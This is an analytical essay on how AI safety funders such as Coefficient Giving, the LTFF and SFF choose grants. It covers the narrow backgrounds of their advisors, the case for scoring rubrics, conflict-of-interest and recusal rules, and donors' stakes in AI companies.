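Green-Lowe counted people as experts in political advocacy if they had several years of full-time work in politics or government, including at least one job persuading other people to adopt a position. Policy research did not count, even at a Washington think tank. He found one clear expert, five borderline cases, and ten people with about a year of incidental experience, such as internships. He counted each borderline case as half an expert and each incidental one as 15 percent, for a total of five experts.

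He classed another 15 people as mainly academic-style researchers, meaning they seemed to spend their time reading and writing long, abstract documents. He also counted each borderline case and three of the incidental ones as half a researcher, which brought the total to 19, or 3.8 researchers for every advocate.

That figure depends heavily on his weights for the five borderline cases. The ratio falls to 2.2 if all five are advocates and rises to 8.6 if all five are researchers, so researchers outnumber advocates at least two to one under any of these weights. Some of the five were vacancies that Longview was trying to fill. He also put recent graduates among the researchers, left out SFF's anonymous recommenders, and counted everyone equally although one funder distributes most of the money.

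Green-Lowe thinks this imbalance explains why funders support so much research, since people appreciate the kind of work they have done themselves. But he also estimated that US AI governance as a whole has three researchers for every advocate. Hiring at random from that workforce would give 18 researchers and 6 advocates in his weighted total of 24 people, and he counted 19 and 5. The funders' staff therefore have almost the same mix of backgrounds as the field they fund. His theory could still be right, because past grants helped to shape the field. Or perhaps most people who took an early interest in AI risk were researchers, and some of them later became grantmakers. A better test would compare how former researchers and former advocates rated the same proposals.

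He reaches his explanation partly by elimination. He argues that advocacy does more good than research, then concludes that only bias can explain the funders' choices. But the funders could have other reasons. A failed campaign, unlike most failed research, can turn politicians against the cause. Lobbying groups also get less favorable tax treatment, which makes donors scarce, and Open Philanthropy gave this as a reason when it rejected his application. The funders may weigh these points badly without simply preferring people like themselves.

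Green-Lowe also looked for grantmaking experience outside effective altruism, and found nobody working on AI safety grants who had ever chosen grants at a traditional foundation. One person had spent a decade as the chief development officer of a mainstream charity, a job that mostly involves raising money. Three had worked for a few years at ordinary nonprofits, and two had held brief, unrelated jobs. Longview employed someone who had run nuclear security grantmaking at the Carnegie Corporation for ten years, but that person worked on a different cause at Longview.

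Green-Lowe credited Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) with hiring a political expert in April 2025, but thought one or two such experts were too few to judge a whole field's proposals. His census may now be out of date for this funder, though nobody seems to have repeated it. Coefficient Giving's *Multiple roles, U.S. AI Policy and Public Policy* (2026) advertises jobs on a new team meant to support bipartisan coalitions, and the funder has also advertised for specialists in China and information security.

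### Knowing the right people

Green-Lowe's method could not show whom advisors know or what they believe. The most detailed account of that comes from Mowshowitz, one of six SFF recommenders in a 2021 round that allocated $9.6 million. Most of the money went to groups whose applications had explicit effective altruist (EA) branding in their titles, although SFF is not an EA organization and the person who runs it does not consider himself an effective altruist. Mowshowitz praised the other recommenders' effort and good faith, but wrote that they mostly reasoned in EA terms, whatever they called themselves, and that only one shared many of his doubts about the movement.

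His figure gives the EA groups' share of the grants but not of the applications. If those groups submitted most of the good proposals, almost any panel would have given them most of the money. So the figure alone does not show favoritism, and his description of how the panel chose the grants is more informative.

Mowshowitz listed ten things that helped an applicant get funded, and one was to associate with insiders without creating a clear conflict of interest. People with such connections knew that the fund existed and what its recommenders looked for. The recommenders were short of time, so they relied on what they or their friends already knew about an applicant. A familiar EA label also reassured them that a group would avoid doing anything harmful or embarrassing. But too close a tie, such as a close friendship, would have barred a recommender from funding the group.

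One applicant was Ought, a nonprofit that built research tools on the language model GPT-3. Mowshowitz's first instinct was that Ought would do harm. Others were more positive, and much of their support seemed to him to come from knowing the people involved, whom he had never met. He eventually stopped opposing the grant, though he was still unsure what Ought was doing. The others may well have been right, since they had information he lacked.

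Even an unbiased evaluator will tend to favor people she knows. Suppose proposals deserve 5 points out of 10 on average, with a standard deviation of 2, and the funding bar is 7. Two applicants each deserve an 8. The evaluator's impression is typically off by 1 point for the applicant she has worked with and by 4 points for the other, who is a stranger.

The weaker her evidence, the closer her rating should stay to the average. The standard formula gives her impression of the insider a weight of 2²/(2² + 1²) = 0.8 and that of the stranger a weight of 2²/(2² + 4²) = 0.2. If she accurately sees both as an 8, the insider is rated 5 + 0.8 × 3 = 7.4 and gets the grant, while the stranger is rated 5 + 0.2 × 3 = 5.6 and does not. Telling the evaluator to be fair would not change these ratings, but finding out more about the stranger would. Mowshowitz suggested hiring people to investigate every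 applicant before the recommenders start.

His account is one participant's view of a single round, held at an unusual time when cryptocurrency fortunes had left the fund with more money than obvious places to spend it. He thought any recommender acting alone would have returned a good part of it. Most applicants therefore had to meet a threshold rather than compete with each other. Personal acquaintance may matter more or less when money is tight.

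### A portrait of the average effective altruist

*Doing EA Better* (2023), written by about ten anonymous effective altruists, makes the broadest complaint about homogeneity. It describes the movement's typical member, whom it calls Sam, as a white man in his twenties or thirties from an upper-middle-class family. Sam studied philosophy, mathematics, computer science or economics at an elite university, read LessWrong as a teenager, and is a utilitarian. Several of the writers fit this description.

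They blamed part of this on the term "value-aligned", which members use for people who share the movement's goals. They argued that in practice it means accepting a package of views, including utilitarianism, a focus on the distant future and a rationalist style of reasoning. They said they had repeatedly seen grantmakers dismiss scientific work because its authors were not aligned enough, and that funders preferred aligned beginners to outside experts. They withheld their names because they feared losing funding.

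That anonymity also makes their experiences hard to check, and the portrait rests on impressions rather than a survey. Its description of Sam as a political centrist may be wrong, since a commenter on *we are incredibly homogenous*, an extract from the essay, cited a 2018 survey in which more than 60 percent of effective altruists leaned left. One of the reforms the essay proposes is a survey of intellectual diversity, which would have tested its main claim. Grant advisors are also only a tiny part of the movement the essay describes, and some, like Mowshowitz, do not belong to it.

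John Halstead, a researcher who has worked in EA organizations, wrote the most detailed reply. He cited one paper suggesting that a group's performance depends mainly on its members' individual intelligence, and another on the costs of diverse teams. He also pointed out that people who call for diversity of every kind rarely ask for more religious fundamentalists or supporters of Donald Trump. The reformers had conceded that people need some shared beliefs to work together, so the dispute is about which differences are useful.

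Halstead defended shared values from experience, saying that organizations that mixed effective altruists with others had found it harder to get things done. That is a good argument for shared values in a team that has to carry out a plan together, but a weaker one for a panel of evaluators, whose disagreements may expose a bad proposal.

The two sides offered opposite anecdotes about whether critics suffer for speaking up. The anonymous group cited Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who reported losing friends, collaborators and mentors after criticizing how effective altruists study existential risk. Halstead answered that people had rewarded him for criticizing GiveWell, a charity evaluator central to the movement. Both accounts may be accurate, since the essay distinguishes criticism of the movement's methods from criticism of its basic assumptions, though Halstead thought his criticism was of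 the second kind.

The blogger Ozy Brennan objected that political agreement is not necessarily a bad sign, because some policies really are better than others. Ansgar, writing with a co-author, replied that if a shared belief is false, a group insulated from other beliefs has no way to find out. Ansgar, an agnostic atheist, added that some of his best discussions had been with Christians in the movement. Members still dispute that the movement is uniform. In AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), Shanil Wijesinghe, who works at a Canadian nonprofit, called it "a values-based movement and not an identity-based movement".

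A more official response, *Decision-making and decentralisation in EA* (2023), agreed that more varied sources of funding would be good but said this would be hard to achieve. It suggested, among other things, that large donors start regranting programs. These programs would add different opinions only if the donors chose regrantors from outside their usual circle.

### From insularity to scoring rubrics

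Green-Lowe thinks insularity leads to bad methods as well as bad choices. Grantmakers who never worked at a traditional foundation have to learn by trial and error, which is hard in AI governance because they get little feedback. They cannot check whether a policy paper made a catastrophe less likely the way a funder of malaria programs can check whether malaria falls. In his view, they therefore fall back on intuition, which favors familiar people and kinds of work.

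He proposes written scoring rubrics as a remedy. He spent five years helping to run annual competitions for homelessness grants in about 30 counties. A rehousing program could earn up to 8 points for providing as many apartments as it had promised, 3 for enrolling clients in health insurance, and 2 for helping them raise their incomes. Independent judges scored the criteria that couldn't be counted, and the organizers published the final ranking. He estimates that a funder giving $100 million a year to AI governance could run such a system for about $600,000, or roughly half a percent of its grants.

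Green-Lowe's evidence that AI safety funders work informally consists mostly of short, vague rejection letters. Another applicant, a Brookings Institution director with more than 15 years in public advocacy, told him that Open Philanthropy had turned him down without detailed reasons after weeks of discussion. But a funder that keeps its reasoning private may still have reasoned carefully. *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (Hazell, 2026) describes how staff at Coefficient Giving write up recommendations for senior colleagues. Longview tells donors what it expects from each grant it recommends, including numerical predictions, though Green-Lowe could not establish whether it does the same for projects it rejects.

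The funders gave Green-Lowe several replies besides the worry that applicants would game a rubric. One LTFF manager doubted that any "functional fund in the world" had formalized criteria. That is too strong, because some foundations publish point-based rubrics. But not all of Green-Lowe's examples support him. Federal law required the homelessness rubrics, and several of the foundation officers he quotes only recommend stating goals clearly and measuring results.

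Another reply is that AI safety grants resemble risky investments more than ordinary charity. ARM Fund's *Our grantmaking process* compares the fund's approach to that of a venture capital firm, which backs many startups and hopes that a few succeed. The fund's team was the first to fund Robert Miles's videos explaining AI safety, when other funders were skeptical of teaching the subject outside academic papers. The videos might not have received funding under a rubric that gave points for publications.

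The LTFF counts its managers' differing principles as an advantage. Three managers reacted differently to the Center for AI Policy, though none was in favor. One thought political advocacy unpromising in general, another worried that the group was blurring the difference between unreliable AI and AI that kills everyone, and a third said he didn't know enough to have a strong view. The fund had also published sample portfolios of twenty hypothetical grants, and by Green-Lowe's reading none of them paid for direct political advocacy. So the managers' principles varied more than the projects they considered. Green-Lowe suggests that a fund that values such differences could have each manager publish separate criteria.

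One LTFF manager once proposed comparing all projects in "micro-dooms", or one-in-a-million chances of catastrophe. A project that lowered the risk by 0.01 percentage points would avert 100 of them. The manager later decided that these estimates were too hard to get right. Green-Lowe answered that a rough order of magnitude would be enough. He added that funders who can't manage even that may as well support every plausible project in the most effective category, which he believes is advocacy. But if nobody can even roughly estimate a single project's value, it is hard to see how anyone could know which category is most effective.

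A rubric would also do little to offset the advisors' similar backgrounds if the same people wrote it, since researchers might award most of the points for the qualities of good research. But a published rubric would let outsiders see the bias. Green-Lowe criticizes Ability Central, a funder of disability programs, for giving five times as many points for having disabled people in leadership as for showing that a project is needed. He can make that criticism only because the foundation published its weights.

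Some other critics of insularity have nearly the opposite complaint, that funders overlook unusual work. Mowshowitz thought SFF favored applicants whose work fit a standard story of impact. *An Opinionated Review of Many AI Safety Funders (with recommendations)* faults Coefficient Giving for relying on easily recognized signs of merit and passing over strange projects that could matter more. Rubrics would probably make both problems worse. They might help an experienced lobbyist whom no advisor knows, but not a theorist whose work looks odd to everyone.

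### Whether anyone else could do the job

Funders can defend hiring from their own circle by arguing that the field is small and young, so few outsiders understand it. Hazell estimated, with low confidence, that only 30 to 60 people in the world investigate AI safety grants full-time. One commenter guessed that about 1,000 people do the work these investigators fund. If nearly all the investigators come from a group of that size, they are bound to know many of the applicants.

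No funder seems to have published figures on where its new grantmakers come from, but recruitment material gives some idea. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety* describes a fellowship for future grantmakers. The desired experience includes published safety research, earlier safety mentorship programs and jobs at safety organizations, though these matter slightly less for generalists. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* asks for at least a basic understanding of AI safety and ideally professional experience in it, but says other expertise can make up for a weaker safety background.

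Hazell joined Coefficient Giving soon after graduate school because he wanted an AI safety job and this was the only one open to him. Alexander asked him in the comments why funders did not simply hire more of the bright young people who want such work. Hazell replied that Coefficient Giving had little trouble getting them to apply. He thought the shortage was of people with perhaps six or more years of work experience who could manage others and build teams.

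Hazell's own start counts against the defense, though it is only one case. A new graduate has no more experience of choosing grants than a lobbyist who has spent ten years in Congress, and knows much less about Congress. The graduate's advantage must be knowledge of AI safety. This advantage is real for theoretical alignment research, and even *An Opinionated Review of Many AI Safety Funders* says very few people can judge such work on its merits. But most of the knowledge relevant to lobbying or computer security comes from outside AI safety, and an experienced outsider could probably learn the basics of AI risk faster than a graduate could gain the outsider's experience.

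Plenty of outsiders were available in June 2025, when Green-Lowe noted that Washington was full of former civil servants, Democrats and moderate Republicans looking for work. One grantmaker told him that public complaints like his made such people harder to recruit. Being too selective also delays grants. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, an appeal that Coefficient Giving published in May 2026, a new hire would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year. The funder routinely fills fewer posts than it planned, and the money those hires would have directed usually sits unspent for another year.

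Political staff can be homogeneous too. Leicht's *The Flood* (2026) argues that Washington has only a handful of AI safety advocacy groups and that most of them follow the same strategy. His example is a draft bill that would have turned the strictest state laws on advanced AI into federal law, in exchange for overriding many other state laws. Prominent safety groups rejected it, and one ran advertisements against a sponsor. Leicht admits that he liked the bill and calls the groups' strategy reasonable, but he worries that no group of similar weight was trying the alternative. If a funder hired all its political experts from these organizations, Green-Lowe's ratio would improve, but the funder might still have no one who supported trying the other strategy.

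Coefficient Giving has some evidence that searching more widely helps. In a footnote to its May appeal, it credits much of its success in launching large new organizations to founders it found outside its immediate networks.

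## Advisors who are also grantees, colleagues or friends

Because the field is so small, advisors will often have to judge people they already know, even if the funder searches widely for new founders. Some funders also want advisors who work in the field. According to *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, the LTFF largely relied on managers who chose grants part-time and spent most of their time doing the kind of work the fund paid for, such as research or running an organization. Such managers know the work well, but they have employers who need funding and friends who apply for it.

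### Kinds of conflict

Open Philanthropy's definition of a conflict of interest covered both actual and perceived conflicts in grants, hiring and purchases. It also asked its staff to deal with potential conflicts, but did not explain how actual, perceived and potential conflicts differ.

Suppose a program officer's sister works for a research group. If the officer investigates a grant application from the group, she has an actual conflict. Until the group applies, the conflict is only potential. If the sister left years ago and the officer no longer cares what happens to the group, she may have no real conflict, but there is still a perceived conflict if a rival applicant who knows about the sister could reasonably suspect one. A perceived conflict can do damage even when the officer is fair, because people who think a funder plays favorites may not apply.

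Open Philanthropy also separated one-off conflicts from ongoing ones. If a grantee offers to pay for an officer's trip to a conference, the officer can refuse, or charge the trip to the funder, and the matter is over. If the officer's husband is an executive at the grantee, the problem returns with every renewal, so someone has to decide in advance who will handle that group's grants. (Shares in AI companies, and relatives who work at them, can create ongoing conflicts across a whole portfolio.)

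### Three sets of rules

Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* keeps its predecessor's definition and nearly the same procedure, but drops the distinction between one-off and ongoing conflicts. Everyone who investigates grants keeps a list of relatives, partners, close friends, past employers, mentors and financial interests that might overlap with their work, and updates it at least once a year. The legal team reviews the lists and recommends a remedy for each conflict. Remedies range from telling the other people who approve the grant, to bringing in an independent reviewer, to taking the investigator off the grant. The choice depends partly on whether another suitable reviewer is available, so the same friendship could lead to recusal in one program and a note to a manager in another.

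Coefficient Giving now also discourages its staff from joining grantees' boards, because a board member owes loyalty to the grantee. It suggests that they attend board meetings as observers or share detailed feedback instead. Staff aren't penalized for disclosing too much, but failing to disclose can be treated as a performance issue. They disclose to colleagues and lawyers, though, so an outsider reading about a grant usually can't tell whether the investigator had a tie to the grantee.

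The LTFF had a smaller staff and handled conflicts of interest more publicly. At first, a manager with ties to an applicant noted them in a shared spreadsheet, and the other managers decided whether that manager should withdraw from the vote. They had always agreed with the manager's own opinion. Oliver Habryka, one of the managers, then published a draft of more formal rules for comment in *Request for Feedback* (2020). The draft dealt mainly with personal relationships and supplemented a separate policy on managers' employers and financial interests.

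The draft called for managers to recuse themselves over a current partner, a partner from the past year or a close relative. They could vote if the connection was a housemate or an older romance that had lasted more than about two weeks, but the fund would publish the connection if it made the grant. The same rule applied to close friends, defined as people who spent roughly four hours a month together, and to joint work with at least $10,000 at stake or more than 50 hours of a manager's time. Managers did not need to mention ordinary friends.

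Habryka accepted several edits, but there seems to be no public record of which version the LTFF adopted. The fund has since closed, so the choice of version now matters mainly for judging its past grants.

At SFF, the recommenders oversee one another's conflicts of interest. In the 2021 round they voted on each declared conflict at their first meeting, and a conflicted recommender could then only answer questions about the applicant. Mowshowitz had to recuse himself from two applications that year. He agreed that this was necessary for Median Foundation but was less sure about Lightcone, and he believed his absence had cost Lightcone a decent amount of money.

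| | Coefficient Giving | LTFF's 2020 draft | SFF in 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current partner | Declare it; lawyers recommend a remedy | Sufficient cause for recusal | Declare it; the group votes |
| Housemate | Declare it if it may create a conflict | Publish it; the manager may vote | Declare it if it may create a conflict; the group votes |
| Close friend | Declare it; lawyers recommend a remedy | Disclose it; the manager may vote | Declare it if it may create a conflict; the group votes |
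| What a recused person may still do | Nothing, in the strictest cases | Give information, but not vote | Answer questions |

SFF's published guide to its 2026 round doesn't include a conflict-of-interest rule. But Mowshowitz, who has served four times, wrote in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* that the core process has stayed the same since 2021, apart from a new preliminary round, so the 2021 rule probably still applies.

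### Habryka's case against recusal

Critics of the LTFF draft were surprised by how rarely it required anyone to step aside. Habryka replied that recusal was a bad tool for a fund like his, partly because for most grants only one or two managers knew enough about the work and the applicants to tell whether the grant was a good idea.

He added that these were usually the managers with a conflict. Someone who thinks an idea is important tends to seek out the people working on it, and may end up helping them. His example was the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank in Washington. As he understood it, people at Open Philanthropy had worked on the projects that grew into the center, and some of them later took jobs there. He assumed that the staff involved had not recused themselves from its grants, because nobody else knew as much about the center.

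The argument also depends on knowledge being hard to pass on. Habryka had not seen it work for a recused manager to explain everything to the others and let them vote. Recused people tended to stop arguing for the grant, and a part-time committee could spend at most about an hour of everyone's time on each one. At the LTFF's later rate of 263 grants a year, even an hour per grant would have taken every manager five hours a week.

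He concluded from these premises that recusal would either make the fund risk missing its most valuable grants, because nobody else would champion them, or lead the other managers to vote yes because they trusted the recused colleague. In the second case, the colleague's opinion would decide the matter without appearing in the vote, which he thought would make the fund less accountable than open participation would.

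Under the LTFF's later scoring system, one person's withdrawal could easily reverse a decision. A proposal with scores of +5, +2 and +1 averages 2.67, just above a threshold of 2.5. If the manager who gave it +5 withdraws because they are a close friend of the applicant, the average drops to 1.5 and the proposal fails. Habryka considered giving conflicted votes less weight instead, but even at half weight the proposal would fail, with an average of (0.5 × 5 + 2 + 1) / 2.5 = 2.2. It is unclear from the scores alone which result is right, because the manager who gave +5 may be biased or may simply know more.

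Habryka also worried that barring managers from funding projects they work with would discourage them from working with the projects they find most promising, and discourage projects from asking managers for advice.

### The wider defense of close ties

One of the draft's defenders cited *Hits-based Giving*, Holden Karnofsky's 2016 essay for Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky argued that a philanthropist, like a venture capitalist, might get most of their results from a few enormous successes. The best opportunities may lack strong evidence and look unwise to most people, so the funder needs staff who know a field deeply. Open Philanthropy had looked for program officers with strong connections, and some of these officers were therefore friends with the people best suited to receive grants.

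Karnofsky admitted that such friendships made it harder to be objective. He thought this would be a major problem for a funder that wanted only the best-proven opportunities, but that a funder looking for hits would do more harm by avoiding these situations too strictly.

The essay makes a good case for listening to people with close ties. It makes a weaker case for letting them vote, since a fund can use their knowledge without counting their scores. Looking for hits also makes favoritism harder to detect. Suppose that one in 20 risky grants succeeds when managers choose fairly, and one in 30 when they favor their friends. After 60 grants, a fair fund would average three successes and a biased fund would average two. That difference is too small to reliably show which fund is biased, even though favoritism would cut the expected number of successes by a third.

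Another commenter on the draft pointed out that chief executives often work closely with the people around them, and may even have lived with them, yet many still make sensible decisions about whom to promote or fire. This is reasonable evidence that friendship doesn't always ruin judgment. But an executive who keeps an incompetent friend usually suffers when the company does badly, while a grantmaker may never learn that a friend's research was useless.

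### What the critics answered

The simplest reply to Habryka was that other people can investigate. One critic saw little downside to recusal, because the remaining managers could still vote for the grant and the recused manager could still tell them what they needed to know. The critic added that recusal would force the remaining managers to look harder at the grants that needed it. Another suggested that the person who knows an applicant should be the fund's contact and somebody else should decide, much as an employer might have different people interview a candidate a colleague has recommended.

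Habryka's answer about time is persuasive for a committee of part-time volunteers, but less so for a funder that can pay reviewers. If an outside expert charged $150 an hour, ten hours on a $150,000 proposal would cost $1,500, or 1 percent of the grant. The difficulty would be finding an expert without ties of their own.

Habryka already did something similar. When the only managers who strongly favored a grant had weak conflicts, the fund looked for more references and other outside evidence, but usually still took their votes into account. So his main disagreement with his critics is that he would let the better-informed friend's view decide the outcome when outside opinions are mixed.

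Some critics thought even the draft's version of recusal was too weak. A recused US Supreme Court justice takes no part in the debate or the vote. One critic wrote that the policy has achieved nothing if a recused manager argues for a grant and everyone else follows. Habryka's own objection supports this point, because he had said that the others would often have to take the recused person's word. The critic proposed that other managers research the application themselves, which would also reduce the advantage of applicants who belong to the community.

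Under SFF's compromise, a recused recommender can supply facts when asked but can't argue for the grant. Recusal also hurts applicants less at SFF than it would at the LTFF, because one other enthusiastic recommender can be enough. If each recommender independently has a 20 percent chance of strongly favoring a project, the chance that at least one does is 93 percent with all twelve taking part and 89 percent with ten. At a fund where only one person understands the project, that person's recusal could eliminate its chance of a grant.

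Some applicants seem to lose grants because of conflicts of interest. Scott Alexander's grants program funded 42 of 654 applications, and he wrote in *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) that some good ideas had gone unfunded for reasons that included "complicated conflicts of interest", though he did not say how many. Commenters on the LTFF draft thought it would be wrong for people to lose funding because of their private lives, especially when few other funders supported their kind of work. Habryka agreed, but said this was a reason to avoid recusal.

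### Disclosure to donors

Habryka preferred disclosure because it let donors judge the trade-off. He opposed copying Open Philanthropy, which he said had stopped publishing most conflicts because of the cost. A critic agreed that the LTFF needed to be more open. Open Philanthropy advised a few rich people who could ask for private details, but the LTFF took money from ordinary donors, who had only its published reports.

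Publishing conflicts of interest has drawbacks. Several commenters thought that nobody should have to reveal a past romance to get a grant, and one feared that people would not apply. One suggested compromise was to let applicants request a particular manager's recusal, since the fund did not publish the reasons for recusals. Others proposed reporting each tie to a third person inside the organization, who would choose a remedy and keep a private record. The Australian public service has a similar system. Habryka was skeptical of adding boards whose members would have even less time than the fund's managers.

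People also argued over how explicit the rules should be. The draft mentioned drug use, intense retreats and the partners of a manager's partner. One commenter warned that such details could make the LTFF look worse than funds with the same problems and vaguer policies. Habryka replied that romantic relationships were behind more than half of the clearest abuses of power he had seen arise from conflicts of interest, and that general policies had done almost nothing about them. He offered to discuss the cases only in private, so his claim is hard to check, but it is a good reason to name the relationships in the internal rules.

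Habryka did not plan to publish conflict statements for rejected applicants, so even complete disclosure of the LTFF's grants would have left out most of its decisions. In the year to March 2023, about 70 percent of applications did not lead to a grant. The draft listed competing with an applicant and having quarreled with them online as reasons to consider disclosure. But if a manager with such a conflict voted against an applicant, donors would hear about the conflict only if the applicant got the money anyway.

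Disclosure can also be too broad to be useful. A reviewer of AI safety charities once told readers to assume a possible conflict with every organization in the review, because confidentiality prevented a full list. A reader objected that this was no more informative than disclosing no conflicts at all.

### Conflicts at Lightcone Commons

Lightcone Commons relies on funders to decide which evaluators to trust. Habryka's announcement has no conflict-of-interest rule and doesn't limit which organizations evaluators may recommend. Unless he has added a rule since, an evaluator could recommend their own employer. Funders can read almost all the evaluations before they commit any money, and can then ignore an evaluator who seems biased.

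That works if funders know about the ties. They can easily find out that Nate Soares, one of the evaluators, is the president of MIRI. Friendships are harder to discover, and *Lightcone Commons* also lets evaluators use pseudonyms, although Habryka expects other funders to trust pseudonymous evaluators less. He suggests that funders who don't already trust an evaluator spend about ten hours on a round. Ten evaluators and 200 applicants have 2,000 possible relationships between them, so checking them all in that time would leave 18 seconds for each.

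Habryka runs the platform, is one of its evaluators, and was one of the LTFF managers who decided to send it most of the fund's remaining money. He also runs Lightcone Infrastructure, for which SFF recommended $1,311,000 in 2025. These facts are public, and Lightcone waived its usual fees on the LTFF's contribution to avoid the perception of a conflict. At 5 percent, the fees on $2 million would have been $100,000.

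A commenter on the LTFF's closure welcomed the waiver but thought it missed the larger issue of bias in where the money goes. The commenter expected many recipients to be friends or former colleagues of the people choosing them, and considered this inevitable and acceptable as long as everyone recognized it. The LTFF's successor, the Transformative AI Fund, promises quarterly reports on what it funds and why, according to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*. Those reports could help by including the managers' ties to grantees.

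### MIRI in the 2025 round

Soares and Malo Bourgon, who became MIRI's chief executive in 2023, sat on the six-member Main Track panel for the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round. MIRI applied in that round, and the fund recommended $1,607,000 for it, the third-largest amount on the published list. Of this, $215,000 was an advance. The other $1,392,000 was a pledge by Jaan Tallinn to match, dollar for dollar, what other donors gave MIRI by the end of the year.

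| Source of the recommendation | Amount for MIRI | Share of that source's total |
|---|---|---|
| Main Track (six people, including Soares and Bourgon) | $46,000 | 0.3% |
| Freedom Track (three people) | $1,561,000 | 11.2% |
| Fairness Track (three people) | $0 | 0% |
| Simulated average of all recommenders | $0 | 0% |

About 97 percent of the money therefore came from a panel that neither man served on. Its members were Mowshowitz, Nell Watson and someone who chose to remain anonymous. If the 2021 rule still applied, Soares and Bourgon could not direct any money to MIRI, and the $46,000 came from one or more of their four colleagues. The figures are consistent with that, but outsiders cannot confirm it because the fund did not publish each person's allocations or a list of recusals.

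MIRI's small Main Track amount does not show that the other four members disliked it, since the Freedom Track's money made a further dollar to MIRI less valuable. Large gaps between the two tracks were also common. Of the eight groups that got more than $500,000 from the Freedom Track, six, including MIRI, got less than a tenth as much from the Main Track.

The rule restricts how conflicted recommenders use their own share of the money, but not how the other recommenders use theirs. All twelve were free to consider applicants from any track, and SFF does not restrict how much recommenders talk to one another outside the process. The Freedom Track's members could have known and admired Soares and Bourgon, or discussed other applicants with them for weeks, and still have funded MIRI within the rules. That may be how recusal should work, since it is meant to leave the decision to people without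 a direct stake.

The totals can't show why anyone supported MIRI. A recommender who wanted to please a colleague could have produced the same number as one who had spent days studying MIRI's plans. The recommenders' value curves from before and after their discussions would be better evidence, along with their ratings of similar groups that had no one on a panel. SFF lets recommenders publish their own curves, as long as they protect colleagues who want anonymity and respect applicants' privacy.

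A second grant shows that it can be hard to decide what counts as someone's own organization. The fund recommended $593,000 for the Eisenstat Research Program, half of it to go through MIRI as the receiving charity. The Main Track contributed $251,000, more than five times what it gave MIRI itself. The published results do not show whether the panel treated this as a conflict for MIRI's leaders.

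### What recusal leaves untouched

A recused person's reputation still influences the decision. When recommenders discuss an applicant, they know which of their colleagues works there, and that colleague's reasoning may have impressed them over several recent meetings. They may be right to take this as evidence that the group is good, but applicants with no one on a panel don't get the same chance to impress them. Researchers have tried to measure how much such connections affect scores in peer review.

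Recused people can also help their own groups indirectly, even without meaning to. For example, Ana and Ben might each direct $100,000 in a funding round. Ben's first choice is a training course that needs $100,000, and his second is Ana's research group, which Ana may not fund. If Ana pays for the course, Ben's $100,000 goes to her group instead. She has followed the rule, and she may believe that the course is the best project available. This can happen whenever funders take account of what others have already paid for.

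Project Catalyst's *Conflict of Interest* sets a stricter rule, which tells community reviewers to stay away from their own proposals and all others in the same category. This would limit Ana's influence if the course and her group were in the same category. In AI safety, it could also exclude most of the people who understand a subject, since many of them work for organizations that apply. A funder could use narrower categories, so that someone who runs a training program could judge technical research but not other training programs.

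Recusal also applies to each grant separately, but the people involved deal with each other again in later rounds. A recommender who supports a colleague's group this year may apply for money next year, when the colleague is on the panel. Both could be a little more generous without promising anything. SFF's changing panels make such exchanges less certain, though some of its 2024 recommenders returned the following year. Lightcone Commons plans a round every three months and wants evaluators to stay on, which should help them learn from their mistakes but would also give them more opportunities to return favors. There is no public evidence that recommenders in either system trade support, though gratitude would be very hard to tell apart from a sincere high opinion.

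Some relationships are easier to end than to manage grant by grant. When EA Funds separated from Open Philanthropy in 2023, calebp wrote that EA Funds was unlikely to let another Open Philanthropy employee chair one of its funds. Coefficient Giving is reluctant to let staff join grantees' boards for a similar reason. But funders can't ban friendships, and banning evaluators who also apply for grants would exclude many of the specialists whom SFF and Lightcone Commons want.

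People may also avoid criticizing someone who could later judge their application. Recusal does not prevent this, because the critic has no declared conflict and the future evaluator may not know about the criticism. The anonymous critics of effective altruism who feared for their funding had this worry, though their fear does not prove that anyone retaliates.

The public argument over SFF's 2026 round gives mixed evidence on whether people involved with the fund can criticize it openly. In *SFF is very suboptimal* (2026), one of that year's recommenders complained about slow decisions, faulty software and several poorly chosen colleagues. Another recommender agreed, but had delayed writing about their own biggest concern because SFF had suggested waiting until it settled a policy in September. One commenter thought a private note might have been better, and another could not recall any other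 grantmaker publicly explaining why their foundation was doing a poor job. The head of the company that runs SFF replied in the thread, corrected several claims and offered to help restore some lost notes. At least one insider could therefore criticize the fund and get a civil reply. An applicant who depends on the next round has more to lose, and people who decided to keep quiet would not appear in the thread.

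## Funders and donors with a stake in AI companies

Recusal and disclosure rules cover advisors' private interests, but donors can have them too. Suppose a foundation owns shares in an AI company, and one of its program officers is considering a proposal to check the company's safety claims. The officer owns no shares and knows nobody at the company, so she has nothing to declare. But if the check finds something alarming, the foundation could lose far more on its shares than it spent on the grant. Handing the proposal to another officer would not help, because that officer would be spending the same foundation's money.

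The shares matter much more in AI safety than they would if the foundation only bought malaria nets, because many AI safety grantees test, study or criticize the companies in which their donors have a stake.

### What the donors own

Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, Coefficient Giving's main donors, were early investors in Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Coacci (2025) reported in *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife* that they had moved a $500 million stake into a nonprofit vehicle to reinvest the returns. The stake's value has since grown with the company. According to Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted*, Forbes later estimated the stake at no more than 0.8 percent of Anthropic, which would be worth up to $7.7 billion at the May 2026 valuation of $965 billion. Moskovitz has said the shares are "entirely in our foundation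 — no personal benefit".

That means he can't spend the gains on himself, which rules out one motive. But the foundation can give away more if Anthropic prospers, and someone who has devoted a fortune to philanthropy may care a great deal about that.

Jaan Tallinn, SFF's main donor, has invested in both DeepMind and Anthropic. People who follow the fund often describe its outside recommenders as his remedy for this conflict. The remedy is partial, because he still chooses and weights them and can adjust the final amounts. Some critics also suspect the recommenders are friendlier to the AI industry than they realize.

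Both men have in effect invested in AI and spent some of the proceeds on making it safe. One objection is that investing in a company looks like endorsing it and makes it socially harder to criticize the company later. A recommender can't solve this problem for Tallinn, because it concerns his public statements rather than his choice of grants.

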